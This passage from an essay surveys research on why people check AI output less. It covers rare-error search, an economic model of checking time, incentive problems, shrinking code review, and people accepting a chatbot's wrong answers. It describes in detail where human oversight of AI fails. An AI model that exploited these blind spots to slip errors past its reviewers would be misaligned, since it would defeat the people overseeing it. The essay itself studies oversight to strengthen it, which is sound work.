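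The usual explanation is that people learn to stop searching sooner when most images contain no target. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes how they then inspect less of each image before answering that no target is there. Most of the time this saves effort and does no harm, because there was nothing to find. False alarms usually fall along with hits, as Cox (2026) points out in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, so part of the effect is a higher criterion for reporting a target.

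People miss extremely rare targets much more often. In a phone game about airport security, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a steep drop.

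This effect is distinct from the vigilance decrement, in which people miss more the longer they work. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two types of target while the total number of targets stayed the same, and they missed more of whichever type was rarer. Time on task and the overall rate of events were equal, so general tiredness could not explain the difference. Similarly, people reviewing an AI system that makes many formatting slips and very few factual errors might keep catching the slips but miss a wrong figure, even while feeling fully alert.

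The effect has proved difficult to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy added bursts of searching, with common targets and feedback, between the ordinary periods without feedback. It also produced more false alarms, as we would expect if the bursts worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target.

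However, rarity doesn't always make people more lenient. In *prevalence-induced concept change*, the other phenomenon in the title of Cox's paper, people widen their idea of what counts as a target when targets become rare. A reviewer who no longer finds factual errors might start to flag clumsy phrasing. A manager who counted flags would then see no decline, even while important errors went through.

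The prevalence effect can make checking fade over time only if errors become rarer or reviewers need time to learn how rare they are. If a new AI model halves the error rate, reviewers may search less thoroughly once they have adjusted to it, even if they aren't tired. The speed of that adjustment matters a lot for AI, but these experiments on rare targets mostly compare stable rates instead of tracking how people adjust when the rate changes.

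### Repeated prompts

Habituation has the least support in these early experiments, though it is perhaps the most familiar from everyday life. A person who has dismissed the same warning fifty times may dismiss the next one without reading it. AI agents that ask for permission before each command create the same conditions, as does the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes.

The closest test is again in Skitka's second experiment. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. This prompt made no difference to either kind of error. That is consistent with habituation, since the prompt was identical whether the instruction was right or wrong, but the prompt may equally have been useless from the start. To demonstrate habituation, an experimenter would have to show that the word worked at first, stopped working, and worked again after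 its appearance changed.

### When the display is a page of text

These experiments used displays whose faults were easy to define and usually quick to see. AI output differs from these displays in ways that make some findings more worrying and others less so.

A missed gauge fault disappeared after ten seconds, and Mackworth's double step was over almost at once. A wrong figure in a report stays on the page, so a reviewer whose attention drifts for a moment can reread the paragraph, and brief lapses should cause fewer missed errors than they did in the clock test. The reviewer's decision about when to stop looking matters more, so the experiments on rare targets, in which people choose when to stop searching, are probably a better guide to document review than the vigilance experiments. Watching an agent act is more like the clock test, because a harmful command may finish before the watcher's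 attention returns.

Each AI output is also new, which might relieve some of the monotony but means that reviewers can't know in advance what an error will look like. *How did I miss that?* compared searches for specific items with searches for anything in a broad category. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific ones and 23% of the broad ones. When only one target in five was broad, they missed 5% of the specific ones and 37.5% of the broad ones. A reviewer checking a report for anything wrong is also searching for a very broad category, and if the AI system is good, errors will be rare too.

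Reading takes time, too. A glance at four gauges costs a second or so, and people still neglected them when they had other work. Checking one AI-written page against its sources can take half an hour. The comforting result that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do may therefore not carry over, because a reviewer with a queue of outputs always has something else to do: the next output. (Whether it is a mistake to move on is a question for the next section.)

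Finally, text doesn't come with a gauge that shows when something is wrong. Skitka's students had an accurate one on the same screen as the faulty aid, but the reviewer of an AI summary usually has to look for the equivalent elsewhere. The system may also leave out the information that would have raised suspicion. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave AI models 64 written radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding. When asked to report everything significant, the models mentioned the dangerous finding nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, mentioned it in 8% of cases. A reader would see nothing odd where the finding was missing, as with the passages Litvak deleted from psychology papers. Code is a partial exception, because a failing test alerts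 the programmer to a problem. But programmers who wait for a test to fail can miss errors the tests don't catch, as Skitka's students missed problems when the aid was silent.

Without an alarm, reviewers who miss errors also overestimate the system's accuracy. Suppose an AI system makes an error in 10 of every 100 outputs. A reviewer who catches 8 of them will think the system is right 92% of the time. If the reviewer becomes less careful and catches only 3, the system will appear to be right 97% of the time. Anyone who adjusts their checking to the errors they notice will then check even less, although the system hasn't improved.

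## The view that people stop when checking no longer pays

A reviewer who checks a reliable system less may be acting sensibly. Checking takes time, and the more often the AI is right, the more of that time goes into confirming correct work. On this view, Grigorev's mistake was believing that the clean-up couldn't touch the live platform. If that had been true, letting the command run would have been reasonable.

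We can't say that someone checks too little unless we know how much checking would be enough. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument about automation complacency in 2000. A person watching several instruments can't look at them all at once, and will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal observer would look at an instrument, then show that the person looked less often.

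Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, applied this standard to earlier data from a flight simulation with one automated task. They calculated the best way to divide attention and how much efficiency was lost by departing from it. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, so their monitoring was poor. But it became more efficient over time, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. The best strategy also did not depend on how reliable the automation was, so reliability alone would not have justified looking less.

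### The value of another minute

For documents, reliability does matter, at least in the model of checking that Lijo sets out. An AI draft contains an error with probability q, and a reviewer checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, finding it takes k minutes on average, and each further minute is as likely to reveal it as the last. The chance of finding the error within V minutes is then

1 − e^(−V/k).

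Lijo borrows this formula from search theory, which Bernard Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. If k is 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors within five minutes and 95% within fifteen.

An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, while one that the reviewer misses takes up c minutes later, often of someone else's time. Finding an error therefore saves c − R minutes. In Lijo's example, R is 10 and c is 600, so each error found saves 590 minutes.

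Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. The expected saving is the chance that an unfound error remains, q × e^(−V/k), times the chance of finding it in the next minute, roughly 1/k, times the saving. The reviewer should stop when

q × e^(−V/k) × (c − R)/k = 1.

At the start V is zero, so even the first minute is worthwhile only if q is above k/(c − R). This is the threshold error rate, and here it is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above the threshold, solving the equation for V gives the best checking time:

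V = k × ln(q / threshold).

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The escape rate stays flat because the reviewer always stops when the chance that an unfound error remains has fallen to 0.85%. That threshold depends on how long errors take to find and how much harm they do, not on the quality of the AI. With a worse AI, the chance of an error starts higher, so the reviewer takes longer to reach the threshold. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate drops below the threshold and the reviewer stops checking.

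Making errors easier to find improves accuracy. If links to sources halved k to 2.5 minutes, the threshold and the escape rate would also halve, to about 0.42%. Reviewers would sometimes spend longer checking, because each minute would catch more errors. At an error rate of 1%, for example, the best checking time would rise from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes.

### The cost of trusting too much

Reviewers decide how long to check based on the error rate they believe, which may be wrong. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer thinks the figure is 1%, they will check for 0.8 minutes when they should check for 12.3. Then 8.5% of drafts will leave review with an error, ten times as many as if they had checked for 12.3 minutes. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but loses about 46 to the extra errors, a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

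More generally, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses k × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, provided they still do some checking. Overestimating the error rate wastes less time, because the extra checking catches some extra errors. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is loses only about 7 minutes. Someone who isn't sure how good an AI is should therefore check more rather than less.

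Lijo also reanalyses an experiment in which consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. Either over-trust or low stakes would produce this pattern. Participants with little to lose from a wrong answer might have checked very little even if they had known exactly how unreliable GPT-4 was.

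### 352 clean drafts

A reviewer who wants to stop checking has to know that the AI's error rate is too low for checking to be worth the effort, and a short run of good drafts is weak evidence of that. An AI that makes errors in 2% of its drafts will produce 20 correct drafts in a row about two times in three.

A reviewer who audits 352 drafts without finding an error can say with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below the threshold of 0.85%. If the rate were exactly 0.85%, the chance of n correct drafts in a row would be (1 − 0.0085)^n, which falls to 5% when n reaches 352. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean audits needed is 3 divided by the threshold.

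The audits have to be thorough and cover the same kind of task. At fifteen minutes each, 352 audits would take 88 hours. Ordinary reviews are a poor substitute because a reviewer who spends 4.3 minutes on a draft misses 42% of errors. If 352 drafts passed reviews of that length, the reviewer could conclude only that the error rate was below about 1.5%.

An AI good enough to go unchecked would also usually fail this test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it would have an 83% chance of making at least one error in 352 drafts. The reviewer would then need to audit more drafts to show that the AI's error rate was below the threshold. Few reviewers are likely to collect this much evidence before they relax, so under the model they can justify checking less far more often than they can justify stopping.

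The test is easier to meet when the stakes are lower. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, the stated costs made checking not worthwhile if the error rate was below 4.5%, which takes about 67 error-free audits to establish. The AI that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so its users could have skipped the review.

### What the model assumes

Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer raises no false alarms and minimises the total expected time spent, including other people's.

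The flat escape rate is one of the more fragile results. If the chance of finding an error changes as the search goes on, the formula for checking time no longer holds and the escape rate changes as the AI improves. If the reviewer stops at the first error instead of using the full time, the escape rate is 0.60% when the AI is wrong 30% of the time and 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time, so slightly more errors get through when the AI is better. The finding about over-trust is more robust, since overrating the AI never makes a reviewer check more or let fewer errors through, whatever the shape of the detection curve.

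Checks such as running a test suite or opening a company's filing are often all-or-nothing. Suppose one check takes 27 minutes and finds any error there is, and an error that escapes wastes 600 minutes. The check is worthwhile if the AI is wrong more than 4.5% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer runs it and no errors escape, but at 4% the reviewer skips it and every error escapes. A slightly better AI therefore leads to much worse final output, even though the reviewer makes the right decision both times.

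Lijo's AI reviewers behaved much like this. They could look up as many as nine figures, and in 96% of reviews they looked up either none or all nine. They switched from none to all nine as the stated error rate rose from 2% to 5%. People may not switch as sharply.

### Who pays for a missed error

The least realistic assumption is that reviewers count the time other people lose to errors. If the reviewer in the worked example bears only one of the ten hours lost to an escaped error, their personal threshold is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the firm would like them to spend about nine minutes on each draft, but it is in their own interest to spend none.

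*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a conflict between a worker and an institution that put different values on success, failure and the worker's effort. The worker decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how hard to check the result.

The paper's default values describe a worker who gets the task right 75% of the time, using 2.5 units of effort, and an AI that gets it right 65% of the time with no effort from the worker. If the worker is poor at finding errors, no amount of checking is worth the effort. Doing the task by hand is worth 2.0 units to the worker, and handing it to the AI unchecked is worth 3.1. But handing it over reduces the value of the work to the institution from 6.75 to 4.9. The institution would have been better off without the AI, even though the worker is unbiased and judges the AI's accuracy correctly.

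In Lijo's model, checking declines smoothly as the AI improves, but Huang and colleagues find abrupt switches between manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation. A tiny difference in someone's ability to find errors can move them from one to another. Two people with nearly equal skills might therefore treat the same AI very differently, and someone may suddenly stop checking without any large change having occurred.

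Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as AI improves, it becomes harder for a firm to secure careful review by paying for it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their research. In a simplified version of the problem, a careful review takes the reviewer five minutes, and the firm can judge the reviewer only by whether the final output is correct. Care changes the result only when the AI has made an error, so when errors are rare, a reviewer who does nothing will still collect a bonus for correct output nearly every time. To justify the effort of a careful review, the bonus has to be worth 500 minutes of the reviewer's time at an error rate of 1%, and 5,000 minutes at 0.1%.

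Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational firm might delay adopting a better AI, choose a less reliable one, or drop the human review and accept occasional failures. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes sentinel tasks as a solution because they reward effort no matter how rarely the AI errs. Planted errors would serve this purpose. If the firm planted an error in one of every twenty outputs and paid reviewers for catching them, the bonus in the simplified example would never have to exceed 100 minutes.

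*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also traces over-reliance to incentives. People accept AI recommendations by default if nothing rewards the effort of questioning them. This is a particular concern in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads make that effort hard to spare.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes the most direct test of whether people check a better AI less, an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. In it, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some had no AI, and the rest had an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was before they started.

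Recruiters with the better AI moved faster and delegated more, as the economic view predicts. But recruiters with the 75% AI made better decisions overall than those with the 85% AI. That should not happen in Lijo's basic model, in which a reviewer who knows the error rate never does worse with a better AI.

If recruiters either read a résumé properly or accept the AI's recommendation, it could be rational for them to stop reading altogether when the AI gets somewhat better. Recruiters may also have cared less about the quality of the hire than an employer would. Or they may have heard "85%" and behaved as if it meant "nearly always". Only the last would be a mistake about the AI, and we can't tell from the overall scores which explanation is right.

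### The effort of correcting

The economic view also implies that people will report fewer errors if reporting one creates more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* by asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten figures that the researchers had prepared and labelled as AI output. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct value.

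People who had to supply the correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%). In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised their criterion for rejecting a figure without reducing their sensitivity.

Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but they did not do consistently better than the others. The bonus was probably too small to show much about whether an economic account of checking is right, since a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence, on top of a fee of £1.95.

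It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of those three and 48 seconds on each of the rest, but they may have become quicker at reading the tables. Everyone also started with the same three tables, and those may have taken longer to read than the others.

General attitudes to AI mattered more. People who had expressed a favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier let more wrong figures through than sceptics did. This fits the model's prediction about over-trust. It also qualifies the near-zero correlation between trust and self-reported checking in Pyae's survey, because Beck and colleagues measured the errors people caught, which is better evidence than people's own reports of how often they double-check.

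The results also show a limit of the detection formula, which implies that a reviewer will find any error given enough time. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Another minute with the table may barely help someone who doesn't know the rules find these errors.

### Twice the code, half the scrutiny

Has less checking done any harm in practice? In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

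The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly over the same period. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. If nearly half of the careful reviews disappeared without a visible rise in errors, many of them may not have been worth the time.

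That conclusion would be premature, because total checking may not have fallen at all. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reversals also happen only after someone notices a problem, and they don't capture security holes, slow deterioration of the code or bugs that surface later. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out a gradual one.

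The reviewers also probably weren't responding to the AI's reliability. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. After allowing for size, author and month, AI-written pull requests were no less likely than others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments. The reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time and a growing queue. This still fits an economic explanation, because a longer queue makes each minute more valuable elsewhere, but reviewers could have behaved this way without judging that the AI's code was safe.

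*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for those without. If reviewers had relaxed only because AI code was good, comments on pull requests without traces should have fallen less. But some of that code was probably AI-written too, and comments per line may have fallen because each change contains more lines.

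### What a reviewer learns by checking

The strongest objection to this view is that reviewers don't know the AI's true error rate. If they apply the formula using the errors they notice, they may stop checking too soon.

One AI in the worked example is wrong 2% of the time. A reviewer who starts with the correct error rate and follows the formula throughout checks each draft for 4.3 minutes, catches 58% of the errors, and so finds errors in about 1.2% of drafts. If they take 1.2% as the AI's error rate, their best checking time falls to 1.5 minutes. They then find errors in about 0.5% of drafts, which is below the rate at which checking becomes worthwhile, so they stop. The AI's actual error rate is still 2%, more than twice that threshold.

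This wouldn't happen with a much worse AI. At a true error rate of 10%, the reviewer's estimate settles at about 9.1% and the reviewer keeps checking. In this example, the spiral affects AI systems with error rates between 0.85% and about 3.4%, which look safe but still need checking. A careful reviewer could allow for the errors they expect to miss, but only if they knew their own catch rate.

Organizations face the same problem on a larger scale because, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out, they respond only to the errors they detect. Suppose a firm reviews 1,000 outputs a month, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The firm sees 16 errors and misses 4. If volume then grows to 4,000 and the catch rate falls to 20%, the firm still sees 16 errors, so its records would suggest that nothing had changed, but it now misses 64.

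Missed errors sometimes come to light on their own. Grigorev learned of his within hours because the platform went down. A wrong figure in a report might never be noticed, or someone else might find it a year later. The economic view is therefore most convincing where people soon learn about the errors they missed.

In other cases, some checking is worthwhile just for the information it provides. Suppose a reviewer has good reason to stop checking an AI but still audits one output in twenty thoroughly. If an update raises the error rate to 10%, the reviewer will find the first error after about 200 outputs on average, and will have missed about 19 others by then. That is a poor result, but a reviewer who had stopped checking completely might never learn that the error rate had risen.

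People who check less may also become worse at checking. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with worse AI became more skilled over time, while those with better AI did not improve. In Lijo's model, lost skill would raise k. If the average time to find an error rose from 5 to 10 minutes, the threshold would double to about 1.7%, and a reviewer could correctly conclude that an AI they had previously checked was no longer worth checking.

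## The view that most people never start checking

People may do little checking even at the start, because they accept what they read unless something makes them suspicious. Grigorev, for instance, questioned the absurd plan but not the tidy-looking destroy command. This view may be more realistic than the fading view and the economic view, which both assume that reviewers check at first and then stop.

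### Understanding as believing

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) presents the most radical version of this view. Descartes thought that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that understanding a statement includes believing it, and that rejecting it takes a second step. Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind, on Spinoza's account, to a library that labels only its fiction, so a new novel looks like nonfiction until someone labels it.

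Both accounts predict the same result if people have time to finish thinking, so the experimenters interrupted them. They told 35 students they would be learning Hopi words and showed them 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the supposed Hopi word was made up. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students said which statements were true.

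| | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True statements identified as true | 55% | 58% |
| False statements identified as false | 55% | 35% |
| True statements mistaken for false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements mistaken for true | 21% | 33% |

The interruption made students less accurate only when the statement was false, as Spinoza's account predicts. When students judged statements they had never seen, they answered "false" more often than "true", so they weren't simply guessing "true" when unsure. But the evidence is thin, because each student saw only two interrupted false statements. The fall from 55% to 35% amounts to roughly 14 answers across the whole experiment.

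*You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), by Gilbert, Malone and Romin Tafarodi, used more realistic material. People read false information about a criminal defendant or a student, and those who were rushed or doing a second task were more likely to believe it. In one experiment, crime reports included statements labeled as false that made the crime look either worse or more excusable. Readers who could concentrate recommended about 7 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6 when they made it look more excusable. Among readers who also had to watch for a particular digit, the recommended prison term was nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime look worse. A hurried reviewer might similarly see a reason to reject a claim and still partly believe it.

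The communication researcher Timothy Levine reached a similar conclusion about lies. According to his *truth-default theory*, people don't normally consider whether a speaker is honest. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an apparent motive to deceive, a shifty manner, an incoherent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. Levine considers this default sensible because most people are honest most of the time, although it leaves everyone open to the occasional liar.

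Few of these triggers are present when someone reads a chatbot's answer. A chatbot has no obvious reason to lie about a date and no demeanor that could reveal a lie, and an answer with a subtle error is still coherent. The remaining triggers are conflicts with what the reader knows and warnings, which on most chatbots are the same for every answer. However, Levine's theory is about deception, and it can't simply be applied to AI errors, because someone can be sure that a chatbot isn't lying and still wonder whether it has made a mistake.

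### What readers notice without trying

The students in Gilbert's experiment knew nothing about twyrins, so they could not judge the statements for themselves. *You don't have to believe everything you read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2008) argues that this makes the experiment a special case. In the paper's own experiments, people with relevant knowledge rejected false statements quickly, even while doing a second task.

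They also tested whether people notice falsehoods when truth is irrelevant to the task. Participants read simple statements one word at a time and judged whether the last word was spelled correctly. Participants took longer to answer "yes" when the statement was false. This suggests that people routinely compare what they read with what they know.

*The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but the bias reversed when they were implausible. These results fit the claim that people accept whatever doesn't conflict with what they know, but are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that people believe everything they understand.

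If the weaker claim is right, acceptance should depend heavily on the reader's expertise. A tax lawyer reading an AI summary of tax law may notice a wrong rule without looking for one. The same lawyer would probably miss a wrong revenue figure for an unfamiliar company. This fits the experiment by Nourani and colleagues, in which trained entomologists noticed the program's mistakes and novices did not. It is also a problem for everyday use, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

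Automatic validation also depends on readers' beliefs, whether or not they are true. In *More than true or false*, Abendroth and Richter (2026) used claims about public controversies, such as the false claim that German biomass could already meet all of Germany's demand for fuel. In the spelling task, people responded about as quickly to false claims that fit their views as to true ones, but more slowly to false claims that contradicted their views. When asked directly whether claims were true, they also made more mistakes on false claims that they were inclined to agree with. A reviewer may therefore not hesitate over an AI error that confirms what they expected.

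### Giving up "I don't know"

People who lack the knowledge to judge an AI's answer can still say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that tested whether they do. Everyone got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that nearly always got these questions wrong.

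In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people with access to it. The gap appeared in all five experiments, including one that showed the advice automatically. When the answers had no consequences, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time, and those with it 9.2% of the time. Yet average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that measured it.

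In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. These stakes raised accuracy among people with AI from 7–11% to 14–17%. They also made people ask for advice less often in the two experiments where asking was optional. But even in the experiment where the stakes had the most effect on "I don't know" answers, people with AI gave that answer only 8% of the time, while people without it did so 41% of the time. At those rates, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it and nothing for someone who declined every question.

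Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the AI is more likely right than wrong, and most people's experience of chatbots probably supports that belief. The experiments therefore show that people overestimated this AI on these questions, but not that they would ignore evidence of its errors, since they were given none.

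The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. Some may have, but vague guesses could be scored as correct. On a question about which vehicle a character drives, "a car" counted as correct, while the AI's answer, "Fiat 500", was wrong. Part of the fall may come from people replacing vague guesses with the AI's specific wrong answers.

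### Cognitive surrender

Puzzles are a better test of whether people check, because people can work out the answers themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people answered seven puzzles from a test where each question has a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

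In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident overall (77% versus 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

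Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. The 79.8% figure overstates how much harm the chatbot did. People without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer. When the chatbot was wrong, access to it lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If it affected only the puzzles on which they consulted it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27% of them. In most of the other cases where people followed it, they would have been wrong anyway.

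Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone failed to check it. A person could work through the puzzle, fall for the same trap and conclude that the chatbot was right. The researchers inferred surrender from people's answers, without observing how they reached them.

The third experiment gives a better idea of how much people were checking. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. If we treat rejecting the chatbot's answer as flagging an error, we can estimate d′ and c from the group averages.

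| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct answers rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Criterion c | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Without incentives and feedback, people could barely tell the chatbot's wrong answers from its right ones. With them, people rejected more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. Many had evidently been able to check but hadn't. Even with incentives and feedback, people accepted most of the wrong answers.

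Stakes had much less effect on the people answering questions about films. This may be because they received no feedback. The type of question may matter too, since people can solve a puzzle by thinking harder but can't work out the color of a uniform in a film they've never seen. Motivation probably helps most when people have some way to check the answers.

### What users say they do

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. It also cites a 2025 survey by the consulting firm EY, in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content; in Germany, 27% did. In Pyae's survey, by contrast, 67% said they double-check.

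These results don't necessarily conflict, because the same person could sometimes rely on AI output without verifying it and at other times double-check it. For example, an employee might check every figure in a client report but none of the facts in a routine email. The samples also differ. About 70% of Pyae's respondents were students, and three-quarters were in computing or engineering.

People have different ideas of what counts as checking. One person might open the original source, while another rereads the answer and decides it sounds right. A survey can't show whether either would have caught an error. Respondents may also exaggerate how much they check because they know they should, and they can't report the times it never occurred to them to check.

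Still, these surveys give some reason to doubt that acceptance is a general default. In Pyae's survey, 68% of respondents said they always verify factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas, while only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. A respondent to Ryser and colleagues' survey wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70–80% when the information had to be correct. People who choose what to check according to the stakes fit the economic view better than the idea that checking never starts.

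Pyae suggests that everyday checking is a habit, much like proofreading, and largely independent of trust. The near-zero correlation between trust and checking is consistent with this, as are written comments from people who said they trusted the chatbot and always checked it. If Pyae is right, some people need no trigger to start checking, contrary to what truth-default theory would predict. But the survey relied on self-reports from a single point in time, so it can't show that people check as they say they do, or that the habit lasts. Sixty-seven percent of respondents also said they preferred to approve a chatbot's automatic actions in advance. That preference may not match what they do, since Grigorev might have said the same even though he had switched off his agent's permission prompts.

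### The first output

If people never start checking, they should miss many errors in the very first output they review. The fading view predicts that they will catch most of those errors and miss more later. An experimenter could test this by planting the same subtle error in the first output for half of the reviewers and in the thirtieth for the other half. Catch rates of 80% and 40% would support the fading view, while 40% in both groups would suggest that there was little checking to lose. (Catch rates at the start of sessions with AI agents come in a later section.)

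The film experiments provide indirect evidence for this view. In the second experiment, people with AI declined to answer 3% of the time, or 0.18 times per person over six questions. Even if all the refusals came on the first question, only about 18% of people would have declined it. Without AI, people declined 44% of the time on average. Unless the first question was unusually easy, AI must have made people less likely to decline from the start. The experiment by Jones and colleagues is also consistent with this view, since most students who disagreed with a wrong advisor gave in during their first conversation. But neither experiment measured how often people checked.

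A low catch rate on the first output could have other explanations. Reviewers might lack the knowledge to recognize the error, decide at a glance that the output looks fine, or believe from the start that checking isn't worth the time. A comparison group that knows the output contains an error would help test the first explanation. If that group also misses the error, the problem is probably not a lack of suspicion.

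The first output in an experiment is also rarely a person's first experience of AI. Two-thirds of Pyae's respondents used chatbots every day. People who don't check the first output in a laboratory may have already stopped checking after hundreds of good answers at home, which is what the fading view predicts over a longer period. To tell the two views apart, researchers would need to study people who have hardly used AI or follow new users from their first week. A high catch rate on the first output would be stronger evidence against the view that most people never start checking, unless the reviewers had guessed the purpose of the experiment.

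## Does polished writing by itself reduce checking?

If polished writing alone makes people check less, an AI system doesn't need a record of good outputs to be trusted, and people could miss its first wrong answer as easily as its hundredth. That would be evidence against the view that checking fades as good outputs accumulate, and for the views that people decide at a glance whether to trust the output or never start checking.

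On the economic view, polish should matter only as a sign of accuracy. Suppose a manager has learned that polished reports from staff contain an error 2% of the time and sloppy ones 10% of the time. With the costs in Lijo's example, the manager should check a polished report for 4.3 minutes and a sloppy one for 12.3. But an AI system can write polished prose whether or not its facts are right. If 10% of its drafts contain an error and the manager still checks each for 4.3 minutes, about 4.2% will still contain one after review, five times as many as if the manager had spent 12.3 minutes on each.

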